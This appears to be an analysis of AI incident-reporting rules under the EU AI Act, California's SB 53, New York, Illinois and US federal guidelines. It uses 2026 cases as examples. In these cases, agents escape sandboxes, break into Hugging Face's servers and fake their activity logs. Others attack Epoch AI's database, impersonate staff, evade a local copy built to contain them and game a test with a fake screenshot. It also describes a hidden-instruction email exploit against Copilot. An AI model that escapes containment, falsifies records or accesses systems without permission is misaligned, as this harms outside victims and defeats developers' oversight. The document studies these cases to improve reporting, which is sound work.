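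Fining OpenAI for a late or missing report would be harder. The duty to report has existed since August 2025, but the power to fine began on 2 August 2026, after the wiki, RubyGems and Hugging Face incidents. The AI Office could perhaps argue that a failure to report continued past that date, but it would still have to show that the event was a serious incident and that the research exemption did not apply.

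The Omnibus gave the AI Office further powers over AI *systems* that a company builds on its own models. The Office can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and order a company to preserve data. These powers would be valuable in an incident investigation, but because they are tied to the rules for systems, the Office probably cannot use them to enforce Article 55.

### Several agents and several causes

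Under Article 73, the provider has to establish a link between "the AI system" and the incident. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that the Commission's draft guidance assumes a single system with a single chain of causes. Interacting agents can cause harm together even when none of them does anything serious on its own.

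The Hugging Face intrusion shows part of the problem. It would be fairly pointless to ask which of the roughly 700 agents caused it, but this did not prevent a report, because all the agents belonged to OpenAI. OpenAI could read every transcript and treat the whole intrusion as one incident.

The difficulty would be much greater if the agents had come from three companies. Each company would have only its own agents' transcripts, so it would see only part of the exchange. One might find that its agent had posted a password, another that its agent had read a public message board, and the third that its agent had logged in with a valid password. Perhaps none of them would think it reasonably likely that its own system had caused the harm. Under the words "directly or indirectly", a regulator could hold all three responsible for reporting, but only after somebody had connected the agents' actions.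 The victim might not be able to do this either, since Hugging Face could not tell whose agents it had been fighting.

This objection concerns guidance on Article 73, which does not govern Article 55 reports. But the definition of a serious incident is the same, and frontier agents are the systems most likely to interact in this way. The Commission could improve reporting without changing the law by asking each company to report its part in a shared incident and having the AI Office match the reports.

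The AI Office would need enough people to do that work. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, but they also handle research funding, AI policy and the rest of the Act. The number who read incident reports is not public. The office was hiring in September 2026, according to Forkast (2026). It can also consult a panel of 60 independent experts and has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). There have been only a few incident reports so far, so a lack of staff has probably not been the main obstacle. It could become one if the Commission widened the definition to include near misses. The NRC had this problem in the 1970s, when it received more event reports than it could analyse.

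## What American law treats as a critical safety incident

California law does not clearly require an AI company to tell the state when its agents break into another company's servers. SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but three of its four categories apply only to incidents that cause death, injury or vast property loss. New York and Illinois have adopted the same definition, and no general federal statute covers the incidents it leaves out.

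### The four categories in SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) treats any of the following as a critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury. (The weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run a copy.)
2. Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
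3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The second and fourth categories depend on the term "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control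 of its developer or user.

Property includes intangible property, whereas the EU AI Act leaves this point open. A fall in a company's share price does not count as a loss. The definition also excludes risks from information that is already publicly accessible and from lawful activity of the federal government.

These thresholds produce strange results. Suppose an agent escapes its developer's control and steals $900 million from a bank. If nobody is hurt and the agent has not deceived its developer, the developer does not have to report the incident. If another escaped agent causes a machine to break someone's finger, its developer must report it, because "bodily injury" has no minimum severity.

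The theft of a frontier model's weights is not reportable in itself either, even if a hostile government takes them. The statute's whistleblower rules use a slightly wider definition, which also covers a theft of weights that leads to damage to or loss of property. That definition helps determine which employees the rules protect, but it doesn't extend the company's duty to report.

### Who has to report, and what the state receives

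SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. That is ten times the figure at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training such a model, even if it never releases it. OpenAI therefore could not argue, as it could in Europe, that a research model it never meant to sell falls outside the law. SB 53's drafters plainly anticipated incidents inside companies, since every report must state whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

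All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour deadline applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. If an AI agent were out of control in a hospital's network but had not yet hurt anyone, the deadline would apply only if the event also met the conditions on deception.

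The required report has four parts:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a "short and plain statement" describing it;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

SB 53 does not require developers to report the cause, the corrective measures or any earlier similar events, all of which an American nuclear operator must include in its written report. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to. The state may therefore wait up to two weeks after discovery for about as much information as a notification would contain. Cal OES must review these reports, but SB 53 gives it no power to demand further details.

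Members of the public can also report incidents through the confidential portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. In principle, Hugging Face could have used it to report the attack on its servers. Cal OES may review reports from the public but does not have to.

Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also send Cal OES a summary of any catastrophic risk assessment they make of using their models internally. They must do this every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule. The state could learn about weak containment from these summaries before an incident happens. But the summaries cover only the assessments a company chooses to make, and the law does not prescribe how thorough those must be.

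#### Confidentiality and the annual summary

Incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law. The legislature reasoned that making a report public could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Cal OES and the Attorney General may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after strongly considering trade secrets and security.

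From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Anonymity will be difficult because so few companies train frontier models. For example, a description of 700 agents attacking a software platform would identify OpenAI to anyone who had followed the news in 2026. Cal OES may have to choose between protecting the companies and giving readers useful information. Its first report may also cover very few incidents.

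#### Penalties

A large frontier developer that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. The smallest company in this group would lose at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue per violation, far below the EU AI Act's maximum. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but don't face this penalty.

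Large developers that break their own published safety framework face the same penalty. That could matter more for the 2026 incidents than the duty to report, because the framework must cover the risk that a model circumvents oversight during internal use. Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This ban gives some protection to people who must rely on a company's own account of an incident.

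#### When a federal rule can stand in

Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's incident-reporting rules. Its reporting standards must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, though it need not require reports to the state. It must also be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.

A developer that wants to follow federal rules in place of the state's declares this to Cal OES. It then complies with state law by following the federal rules, and violates state law if it doesn't. Because these federal rules can include guidance documents, a voluntary federal standard could become enforceable against a company that chose to rely on it.

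### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as sharing one core template. All three define a critical safety incident identically, as Arnold and Llerena point out, so the gaps in California's definition will also exist in New York and Illinois.

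| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Four categories | The same four | The same four |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days from discovering the incident | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred, or from learning enough to reasonably believe it did | 72 hours from learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
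| Recipient of ordinary reports | Cal OES | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Duty to report starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| First public-sector summary | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |
| Power to adjust the rules | Cal OES may recognise equivalent federal rules | The office may make rules and consider extra reporting requirements | The agency must designate equivalent federal rules |

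The deadlines differ by more than their lengths suggest, because they also start at different points. In California the 15 days start when the developer discovers "the critical safety incident", so a company still working out whether an event meets the definition can argue that the clock has not started. That argument is harder to make under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), because the 72 hours can start once the company has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same test.

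If the Hugging Face case was reportable, it shows how the tests might differ. OpenAI connected its alarm to the intrusion on 20 July. Counting from that date, a California report would have been due by 4 August and a New York or Illinois report by 23 July, had those laws been in force. OpenAI went public on 21 July, so neither deadline would have required it to do so sooner.

A regulator in New York might instead count from the first warning signs in late May. But it would have to show that those signs were enough to support a reasonable belief that every part of the definition was met, which would be difficult.

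From January, a developer will probably treat 72 hours as the deadline everywhere, since a critical safety incident under one state's law will usually count as one under the others. California's 15-day deadline will then matter only if neither of the other two laws applies to the company or the event.

New York's rulemaking power could become the most important difference. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law, 2026) lets the new office consider additional reporting or publication requirements, including for information after a critical safety incident. The office could use this power to ask for causes and corrective measures, which the statute doesn't require. The wording might also cover events below the threshold, though a company could object that the office was rewriting the legislature's definition.

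In California, by contrast, the Department of Technology will make annual recommendations on updating the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but the law does not require it to review the definition of a critical safety incident.

The states also differ in what they let their agencies share. New York's office may pass on both incident reports and summaries of companies' internal risk assessments. The corresponding provisions in California and Illinois mention incident reports but not those summaries. Arnold and Llerena find such limits puzzling, because assessments of unreleased models are probably among the best sources of information about national security threats, which state agencies are poorly placed to handle alone.

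Illinois also requires large developers to commission an independent audit every year from 2028. The auditors will check the company's safety framework, including its procedures for identifying critical safety incidents. The Act does not expressly require them to check whether the company reported its incidents, because the reporting duty is in a different section. Still, an auditor who finds an unreported incident while testing those procedures would have good reason to mention it.

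### Whether the Hugging Face attack met the definition

The attack on Hugging Face clearly falls outside three of the four categories. Nobody was hurt, the known damage was far below $1 billion, and the attack did not involve stolen weights. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer. Arnold and Llerena break this category into three conditions and find some doubt about whether the attack met each one.

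**Deceptive techniques against the developer.** OpenAI's agents bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information, which could count as deceiving the company. Or they could have just been using every available means to solve the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, no public evidence showed whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the METR and Redwood Research investigation found that the agents faked parts of their own activity logs. Falsifying a record that a developer could use to check on an agent is a fairly clear example of deception that undermines monitoring. OpenAI might reply that the agents were trying to satisfy the test's grader, not to subvert the company's oversight. That argument would be worth making because SB 53 does not define "deceptive techniques", but the condition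 now looks more likely met than not.

**Outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour.** The statute's exclusion for evaluations applies only to the fourth category, and only to a test designed to elicit this particular behaviour. The attack began in an evaluation of whether OpenAI's models could hack a practice target. Arnold and Llerena consider this condition arguably met, because the test does not seem to have been designed to elicit an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the text better than that of KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, which states that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

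Arnold and Llerena think the hardest condition to meet is **a demonstration of materially increased catastrophic risk**. Better hacking skills make a catastrophe more likely, but so do most improvements in a model's abilities, and the limited harm to Hugging Face was far below 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

There is also a reasonable case that the agents' behavior showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. SB 53 lists autonomous cyberattacks and evading a developer's control among the routes to catastrophe, and the agents did both. They also coordinated in large numbers, and OpenAI did not stop them. This is evidence of a higher risk than anyone could have known from a test score alone. But the law sets no baseline for "increased" and no threshold for "material", so a court could reasonably decide this condition either way.

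California officials decided that the attack did not qualify. Jonathan Snow, deputy director of the Homeland Security Division at Cal OES, told a state Assembly committee on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Snow's view carries weight because his office receives the reports, but it doesn't bind a court. His conclusion was sensible given what was public at the time, before METR and Redwood Research published their findings in late August. It would be harder to defend now without explaining why falsified logs and a coordinated attack do not show an increased risk.

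Mission Local writes that SB 53 also didn't cover the German wiki case or the break-ins by Anthropic's models. This seems right for the categories that require harm. The fourth category could apply only if the models had deceived their own developer, and breaking into an outsider's system does not by itself show that they did.

California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, KQED notes. The victim of an AI agent may therefore have to tell the public about an attack, while the company that ran the agent has no duty to tell anyone.

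#### The Attorney General's lawsuit

Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reported on 2 October that California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, had opened an investigation into the attack and subpoenaed OpenAI. Bonta sued in November. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The complaint could still include a claim based on SB 53, because California's unfair competition law lets the state sue over breaches of other statutes.

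The complaint alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, has refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about, and broke its own internal policies. No court has ruled on these claims, and the number depends on what counts as losing control. In July, KQED wrote that nobody in Sacramento or Washington could say how often models went rogue at companies that didn't mention it. If the allegation is accurate, the state got part of the answer for one company from an investigation, not from the reporting system it had set up ten months earlier.

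### The arguments over a narrow threshold

A narrow threshold protects Cal OES, which also handles fires and earthquakes, from the kind of overload the NRC had in the 1970s. But there are so few frontier developers that the number of reports would be manageable even with a lower threshold. If OpenAI had reported each of the 80 alleged losses of control separately, the total would have been about half of the 165 written reports the NRC received from nuclear operators in 2024. Cal OES would need people who understand AI to read them.

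Cost is a fairly weak argument against wider incident reporting, because the security costs OpenAI complains about come mostly from containing and monitoring models. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites the company's complaint that tighter security in training and testing has caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In the same article, Darren Kimura, a chief executive, argues that smaller competitors may struggle to absorb such costs. But once a company knows what happened, filling in a form with four short answers takes little work. Arnold and Llerena therefore suggest keeping narrow categories for burdensome disclosures and using wider ones where the report is brief.

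Confidentiality is a more serious concern, because an incident report may describe an unfixed security flaw. If companies had to report every escape, state agencies would hold a growing collection of these descriptions and become attractive targets for hackers. The public-records exemption doesn't protect against theft. But an agency can restrict access, and a first report could leave out the technical details an attacker would need.

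The best argument for a narrow threshold is probably that a broad one would give companies a reason to avoid difficult tests. A developer that looks hard for deception will find more of it than one that barely looks. If developers had to report every finding to the state, the careful developer would appear more dangerous and might attract more investigations. SB 53 addresses this problem by excluding evaluations designed to elicit deception.

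The law could still require developers to report an escape onto somebody else's servers. Developers don't run tests in order to attack uninvolved companies, so having to report such an attack gives them a reason to improve the sandbox. But the requirement could also discourage them from searching their old logs. To address this, Arnold and Llerena propose setting minimum requirements for risk assessments and letting companies combine and anonymise some reports so that they aren't punished for finding problems. They would allow periodic reporting for many events and require quick notice only for the most severe.

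Their main objection to the current threshold is that it requires companies to know too much in advance. Whether an agent was deceptive, or showed an increased risk of catastrophe, may only become clear after an investigation. A reporting system should produce that information, but under SB 53 the developer doesn't have to report until it already has it. And when an incident does kill people or destroy a billion dollars' worth of property, the government is unlikely to need a report to learn of it.

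Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of events most likely to change how governments and the public understand the risks. These include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced biological or hacking abilities, and safety or security failures. Model theft and loss of control would count even if no harm followed. "Unexpected" is fairly vague, so the wider duty would need examples or detailed rules. But a company can usually tell whether its model has entered a system without permission much sooner than it can tell whether the model has materially increased catastrophic risk.

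Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that held the August hearing, said it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies met the law's thresholds when it passed. She added that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Under such a high threshold, Cal OES cannot easily tell whether an absence of reports means that nothing serious has happened, that companies interpret the law narrowly, or that they are ignoring it.

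*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer and colleagues (2026), is more sympathetic to SB 53. It presents the law as a way to gather evidence about AI risks while policymakers are unsure what to regulate. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and governments check their claims. Singer and colleagues still want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also think that how the state sorts incoming incident information is one of the early choices that will shape its approach for years. Some of the contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law, including Cal OES, Anthropic and OpenAI.

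The incident rules are the weakest part of SB 53 for gathering evidence. The published frameworks and summaries of internal assessments can still inform policymakers, but both describe risks as the company sees them, while incidents are valuable because they can show that the company was wrong.

OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the company wants the law to require monitoring of new models during training and evaluation for potentially serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems. Such monitoring would address long delays in discovering incidents, which a reporting deadline cannot fix. The proposal may still be good even though it could give OpenAI an advantage over rivals with less money for security. Eighteen days earlier, Hugging Face's chief executive had called for compulsory disclosure of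 hacks by agents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), but developers must still apply SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident.

### The federal position

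Bills are before Congress, but the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. Federal officials have instead relied on demands, voluntary standards and existing powers.

In October 2026, after Anthropic's models had submitted real visa applications and a false police tip, a White House task force demanded that AI companies disclose such incidents immediately. It assigned the process to Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official. A White House demand does not by itself create a legal duty for private companies, although the headline of Curi, Caputo and Fried's article calls it a "mandate". For the demand to be binding, Congress would have to pass a statute, or an agency would have to use an existing power or write the requirement into a contract.

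Companies may comply anyway, because they want government contracts and goodwill, and few would want the White House to learn of an incident from the press. The demand to report "immediately" is also stricter than any of the three states' deadlines. But no reporting law requires companies to comply, and doing so would not satisfy their state duties unless the state had accepted the federal process as a substitute.

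The same month, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary guidelines. The term "control incident", which Hoefer discusses, comes from these guidelines. A control incident need not cause harm, so the Hugging Face attack easily fits the definition, and the German wiki probably does too.

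The federal definition is therefore much more useful than the states' definitions, but it carries no general duty to report. The states' substitution clauses offer one way to combine the federal definition with the states' duty to report. If the federal practices set sufficiently strict reporting standards, Cal OES could designate them, and a developer that opted in would have to follow them under state law. But a company has little reason to opt into a federal rule that makes it report far more often. New York's law at least requires developers that use a federal substitute to send their reports to the state at the same time.

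Federal law can also weaken the states' rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If a defence contract required a company to keep certain incidents secret, the company could argue that it did not have to report them to California.

Duball describes companies beginning to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework laid out by President Trump, while the Federal Trade Commission was reportedly stepping up an investigation of OpenAI and other developers. The commission can already compel companies to hand over documents. But like Bonta's subpoena, such an order applies only to companies an agency has decided to investigate, usually after someone else has revealed an incident.

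As of early December 2026, only California's among these state and federal arrangements imposes a standing legal duty on frontier developers to report AI incidents. New York's and Illinois's will do so from 1 January 2027.

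## Near misses, investigation and protection for those who report

Most safety incidents in other industries harm nobody. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a hospital study in which 82 per cent of reported incidents caused no harm, 18 per cent caused minor or temporary harm and under 1 per cent caused major harm. It also cites an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. If AI is similar, laws that require reports mostly after harm has occurred, as those of the EU and the three American states do, miss most of the evidence about which safeguards are failing.

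A wider threshold would not be enough, since the NRC received a prompt report of a near miss at Davis-Besse in 1977 and learned almost nothing from it. To find out what makes reporting useful, Wei and Heim compared systems in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They sorted the systems by seven design choices: the goal, who reports to whom, the type of incident, how close it came to harm, whether the law compels reporting, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens afterwards. Few systems aim both to learn from incidents and to hold companies responsible, because the two goals often require opposite choices. For example, a pilot will describe a mistake more freely to someone who cannot fine the airline. Wei and Heim describe what other industries built, but they do not weigh the benefits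 of reporting against its drawbacks.

AI has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), a review of how regulators and independent projects define, classify, monitor and report AI incidents. The EU's definition requires actual harm, whereas the AI Incident Database, a crowdsourced public collection, also accepts near harm, so their records are hard to combine.

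The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, using information public by 31 August. Fewer than 30 per cent of them (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for incident reporting and near-miss sharing. One indicator covers both activities, so the number that collect near misses could be lower. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that most reporting provisions name a recipient but leave the trigger, the deadline or both undefined.

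### GovAI's seven recommendations

The public learned of the year's incidents from outside researchers, victims, government testers and the companies themselves, even though reporting laws were already in force. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI governance think tank GovAI, takes this as a sign of serious gaps and recommends seven changes. The table lists each change with the failing it addresses.

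| Recommendation | Failing it addresses | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Extend mandatory reporting to near misses | Most duties begin only after serious harm | California officials found that the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | Rules for products on sale may not apply to tests | Most of the attack came from a research model OpenAI never meant to release |
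| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | The developer chooses the investigators and their scope | The outside investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded the adequacy of its safeguards |
| Require more reliable attribution of agents | Victims cannot tell whose agent attacked them | Hugging Face published without knowing which model was responsible |
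| Specify what data developers must preserve | Investigators depend on whatever the company kept | Anthropic revised its explanation after replaying saved runs |
| Pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports | Openness exposes a company to penalties and lawsuits | California's lawsuit cites what it calls OpenAI's own admissions |
| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share the lessons | No outsider confirms the repair | OpenAI repaired its software service in early July and resumed the tests that led to the attack |

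A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from penalties or liability if it meets certain conditions. The sixth recommendation matters more if lawmakers adopt the first, because a company that must report the near misses it finds has more to lose by looking for them.

### A near-miss threshold, tried on three cases

The hardest part of the first recommendation is deciding which near misses count. A bill in the US House would require developers of frontier models to report dangerous capabilities, as PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) reported on 25 June. InternetUA's *У США хочуть зобов’язати AI-компанії повідомляти про небезпечні збої* (2026), a Ukrainian news item evidently about the same bill, lists reporting triggers that don't require harm to have occurred, including attempts to evade control, gain unauthorised access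 or resist shutdown. Developers would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department and could face fines of up to $2 million. The bill has not become law.

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, instead defines an incident as any event that weakens a claim in a developer's "national security case". The developer would write this case before releasing a frontier system, as a structured argument that the system poses no unacceptable threat, with test results behind each claim. It would have to report any later incident within 24 hours. Suppose a company has claimed its model cannot meaningfully help a non-expert attack critical infrastructure, then finds the model giving someone step-by-step help with an attack on an electricity substation. The company would have to report this even if the power supply was not disrupted.

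Ortega modelled the proposal on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, all of which cover some events that harm nobody. For example, a laboratory must report a genetically engineered organism that escapes containment, even if it comes nowhere near making anyone ill. He objects to the OECD's wording, which covers events that "could plausibly lead to" serious harm, because the staff on duty may not know enough about a field such as water treatment to judge what is plausible. Under his proposal, they would do most of that thinking before a model's release.

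Ortega concedes that a developer with fewer claims has fewer incidents, and suggests that the government review each case to make sure it contains the important claims. The proposal also covers only publicly deployed systems, so it would miss most of the 2026 incidents, though he notes that developers could write similar cases for internal use.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the voluntary federal guidelines, cover training and evaluation. Their definition of a control incident turns on "significant uninstructed actions", which leaves companies to decide what is significant. A workable legal threshold could keep the idea of an uninstructed action and replace "significant" with a test of containment, as in biology:

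> A developer or tester must notify the authority, even if no harm results, when an AI agent, without instruction from its operator or an outside attacker, (a) enters or tries to enter a computer system, account or official channel that the owner has not opened to it, or (b) gets past a safeguard meant to contain or monitor it, leaving at most one working safeguard between the agent and other people's systems. Behaviour that a test was designed to produce need not be reported if all its effects stay inside the test environment.

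The first notice could be due within 72 hours, counted as in New York and Illinois.

In late May, OpenAI staff saw agents on the internet that had got past the sandbox, and probably no other working safeguard kept those agents out of outsiders' computers. Part (b) would have required OpenAI to notify the authority then, about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. The authority might have done nothing with the notice, but OpenAI's security team would have had a written record to connect with the software failure in early July.

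In October, the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave frontier agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes how the agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, for answers that did not exist, tried to attack its database and impersonated its staff. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, but they worked out that it was a copy and went back to the real one twice. Nobody was harmed. Part (a) clearly covers the attempted attack, and the words "or tester" place the duty on Trajectory, which the state laws do not bind unless it trains frontier models itself. Trajectory might argue that it had instructed the agents to persist, so the final text should say that general encouragement is not an instruction to break in.

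Arnold and Llerena mention a METR test in which a model, asked to update a web app, took a screenshot of a fake version instead. Researchers should study this kind of cheating, but an authority does not need a notice about it within three days. A sensible reading of the draft excludes it. But on a strict reading, whoever was checking the screenshot counts as a "monitor" that the model got past, and part (b) would apply if the sandbox was the only other safeguard. Limiting "monitor" to systems that watch for unsafe behaviour would fix this, and would still cover the activity logs that agents falsified in the Hugging Face case.

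A more common false positive under the draft would be an agent that tries a staff-only link or a default password while looking for a manual, fails, and moves on. Part (a) covers that attempt, which could happen thousands of times a month. Companies could report these failed attempts as a monthly count, without a narrative. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points out that EU rules for financial firms already group related incidents that share a root cause. Grouping would also give a practical answer to whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many, which Sidhu and colleagues leave open.

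Reporting thresholds based on events would not cover a worrying calculation, such as TEPCO's estimate of the tsunami that could hit Fukushima. For AI, rules on risk assessments would have to cover such calculations.

### Evidence and an independent investigator

Investigators need records beyond the initial notice to find out why an incident happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes an exploit in which testers hid instructions in an email, and Microsoft's Copilot agent then gave them a user's sensitive information. An investigator who saw only the agent's actions could easily conclude that it had misbehaved on its own. The email shows that somebody tricked it, and under the federal guidelines this determines whether the event counts as a control incident.

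Sidhu and colleagues want companies to preserve the technical record (what users asked, what the agents did and any change in their permissions) and the organisational context (who approved the setup and which safeguards the company believed it had). An agent's transcript would not show, for instance, that two OpenAI teams held different pieces of the same problem.

Agents can also tamper with the record, as some did in the Hugging Face attack, so companies need to keep a copy that the agents cannot edit. The federal guidelines call for tamper-resistant logs, Hoefer notes, along with root-cause analysis and stronger controls before the agents resume work. But the guidelines are voluntary and the details are unsettled: NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed evidence collection among the areas for further work in November. ("SI" is the US government's abbreviation for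 "super intelligence", its current term for AI.)

A legal duty to preserve evidence seems necessary because, according to Wei and Heim, companies that fear lawsuits sometimes deliberately keep fewer records. The usual objection, users' privacy, applies less to the 2026 incidents because most of them began in tests with no customers involved.

Other industries use two kinds of investigator. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but has no regulatory power. It lets the companies involved and outside experts take part, and Wei and Heim think they are more willing to cooperate because the NTSB cannot regulate them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended a similar agency for AI in 2024. Ortega prefers the nuclear arrangement, in which the regulator investigates and can then order changes. He would let the regulator query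 the model extensively, examine some of its internals and read the developer's documents.

Ortega's version leads to faster repairs. The NTSB's version works better when the regulator is part of the problem, as the NRC was before Three Mile Island. A separate investigator with Ortega's access, whose recommendations the regulator must answer in public, would keep most of both advantages. It would also set its own scope, unlike METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in November on a proposal that Congress might use to create such an investigator.

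### Blame-free reports and public accountability

Advocates of confidential reporting usually cite aviation. Since 1975, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the airline regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes the reporter's identity, and the FAA generally cannot use the report to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports, some with information not available from any other source. International aviation rules also require near misses to be investigated without assigning blame.

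Aviation has separate systems for learning and punishment. Pilots can report to NASA in confidence, but airlines must still report certain accidents and collisions directly to the FAA, which can penalise them. A pilot's confidential report doesn't prevent an investigation of a crash.

American railways copied the confidential system, again run by NASA, but it largely failed. Only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim suspect that AI developers would be equally hard to persuade to join. Developers compete fiercely, guard technical details and have almost no unions, which help run some of aviation's other voluntary programmes.

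NASA can also hide a pilot's identity because there are so many pilots, whereas there are too few frontier developers to hide which one a report came from. Confidentiality would therefore protect an individual engineer better than a company. A channel for employees is probably the part of the aviation model most worth copying, particularly because automated monitoring misses many incidents. People rather than monitors reported 38.3 per cent of incidents in generative AI cloud services, according to research that Sidhu and colleagues cite.

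There is also evidence in favour of accountability, which suggests that reporting to somebody who can punish you does not necessarily ruin a system. Wei and Heim cite a study of American laws that require companies to report cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general. Complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1 per cent, possibly because companies became more careful. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent.

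The case for a safe harbour is that opponents in court can use a candid report to show what failed and when the company knew. Hoefer describes such a report as valuable to plaintiffs, regulators and prosecutors. Criminal liability may be the smaller risk. Fischer and Presta note that the federal hacking law requires proof of intentional access, which is hard to establish when an agent acted by itself. Lawsuits and civil penalties are more realistic risks. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* therefore proposes protecting developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. In one survey, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. This supports the case for protection, although the survey measured stated intentions rather than behaviour.

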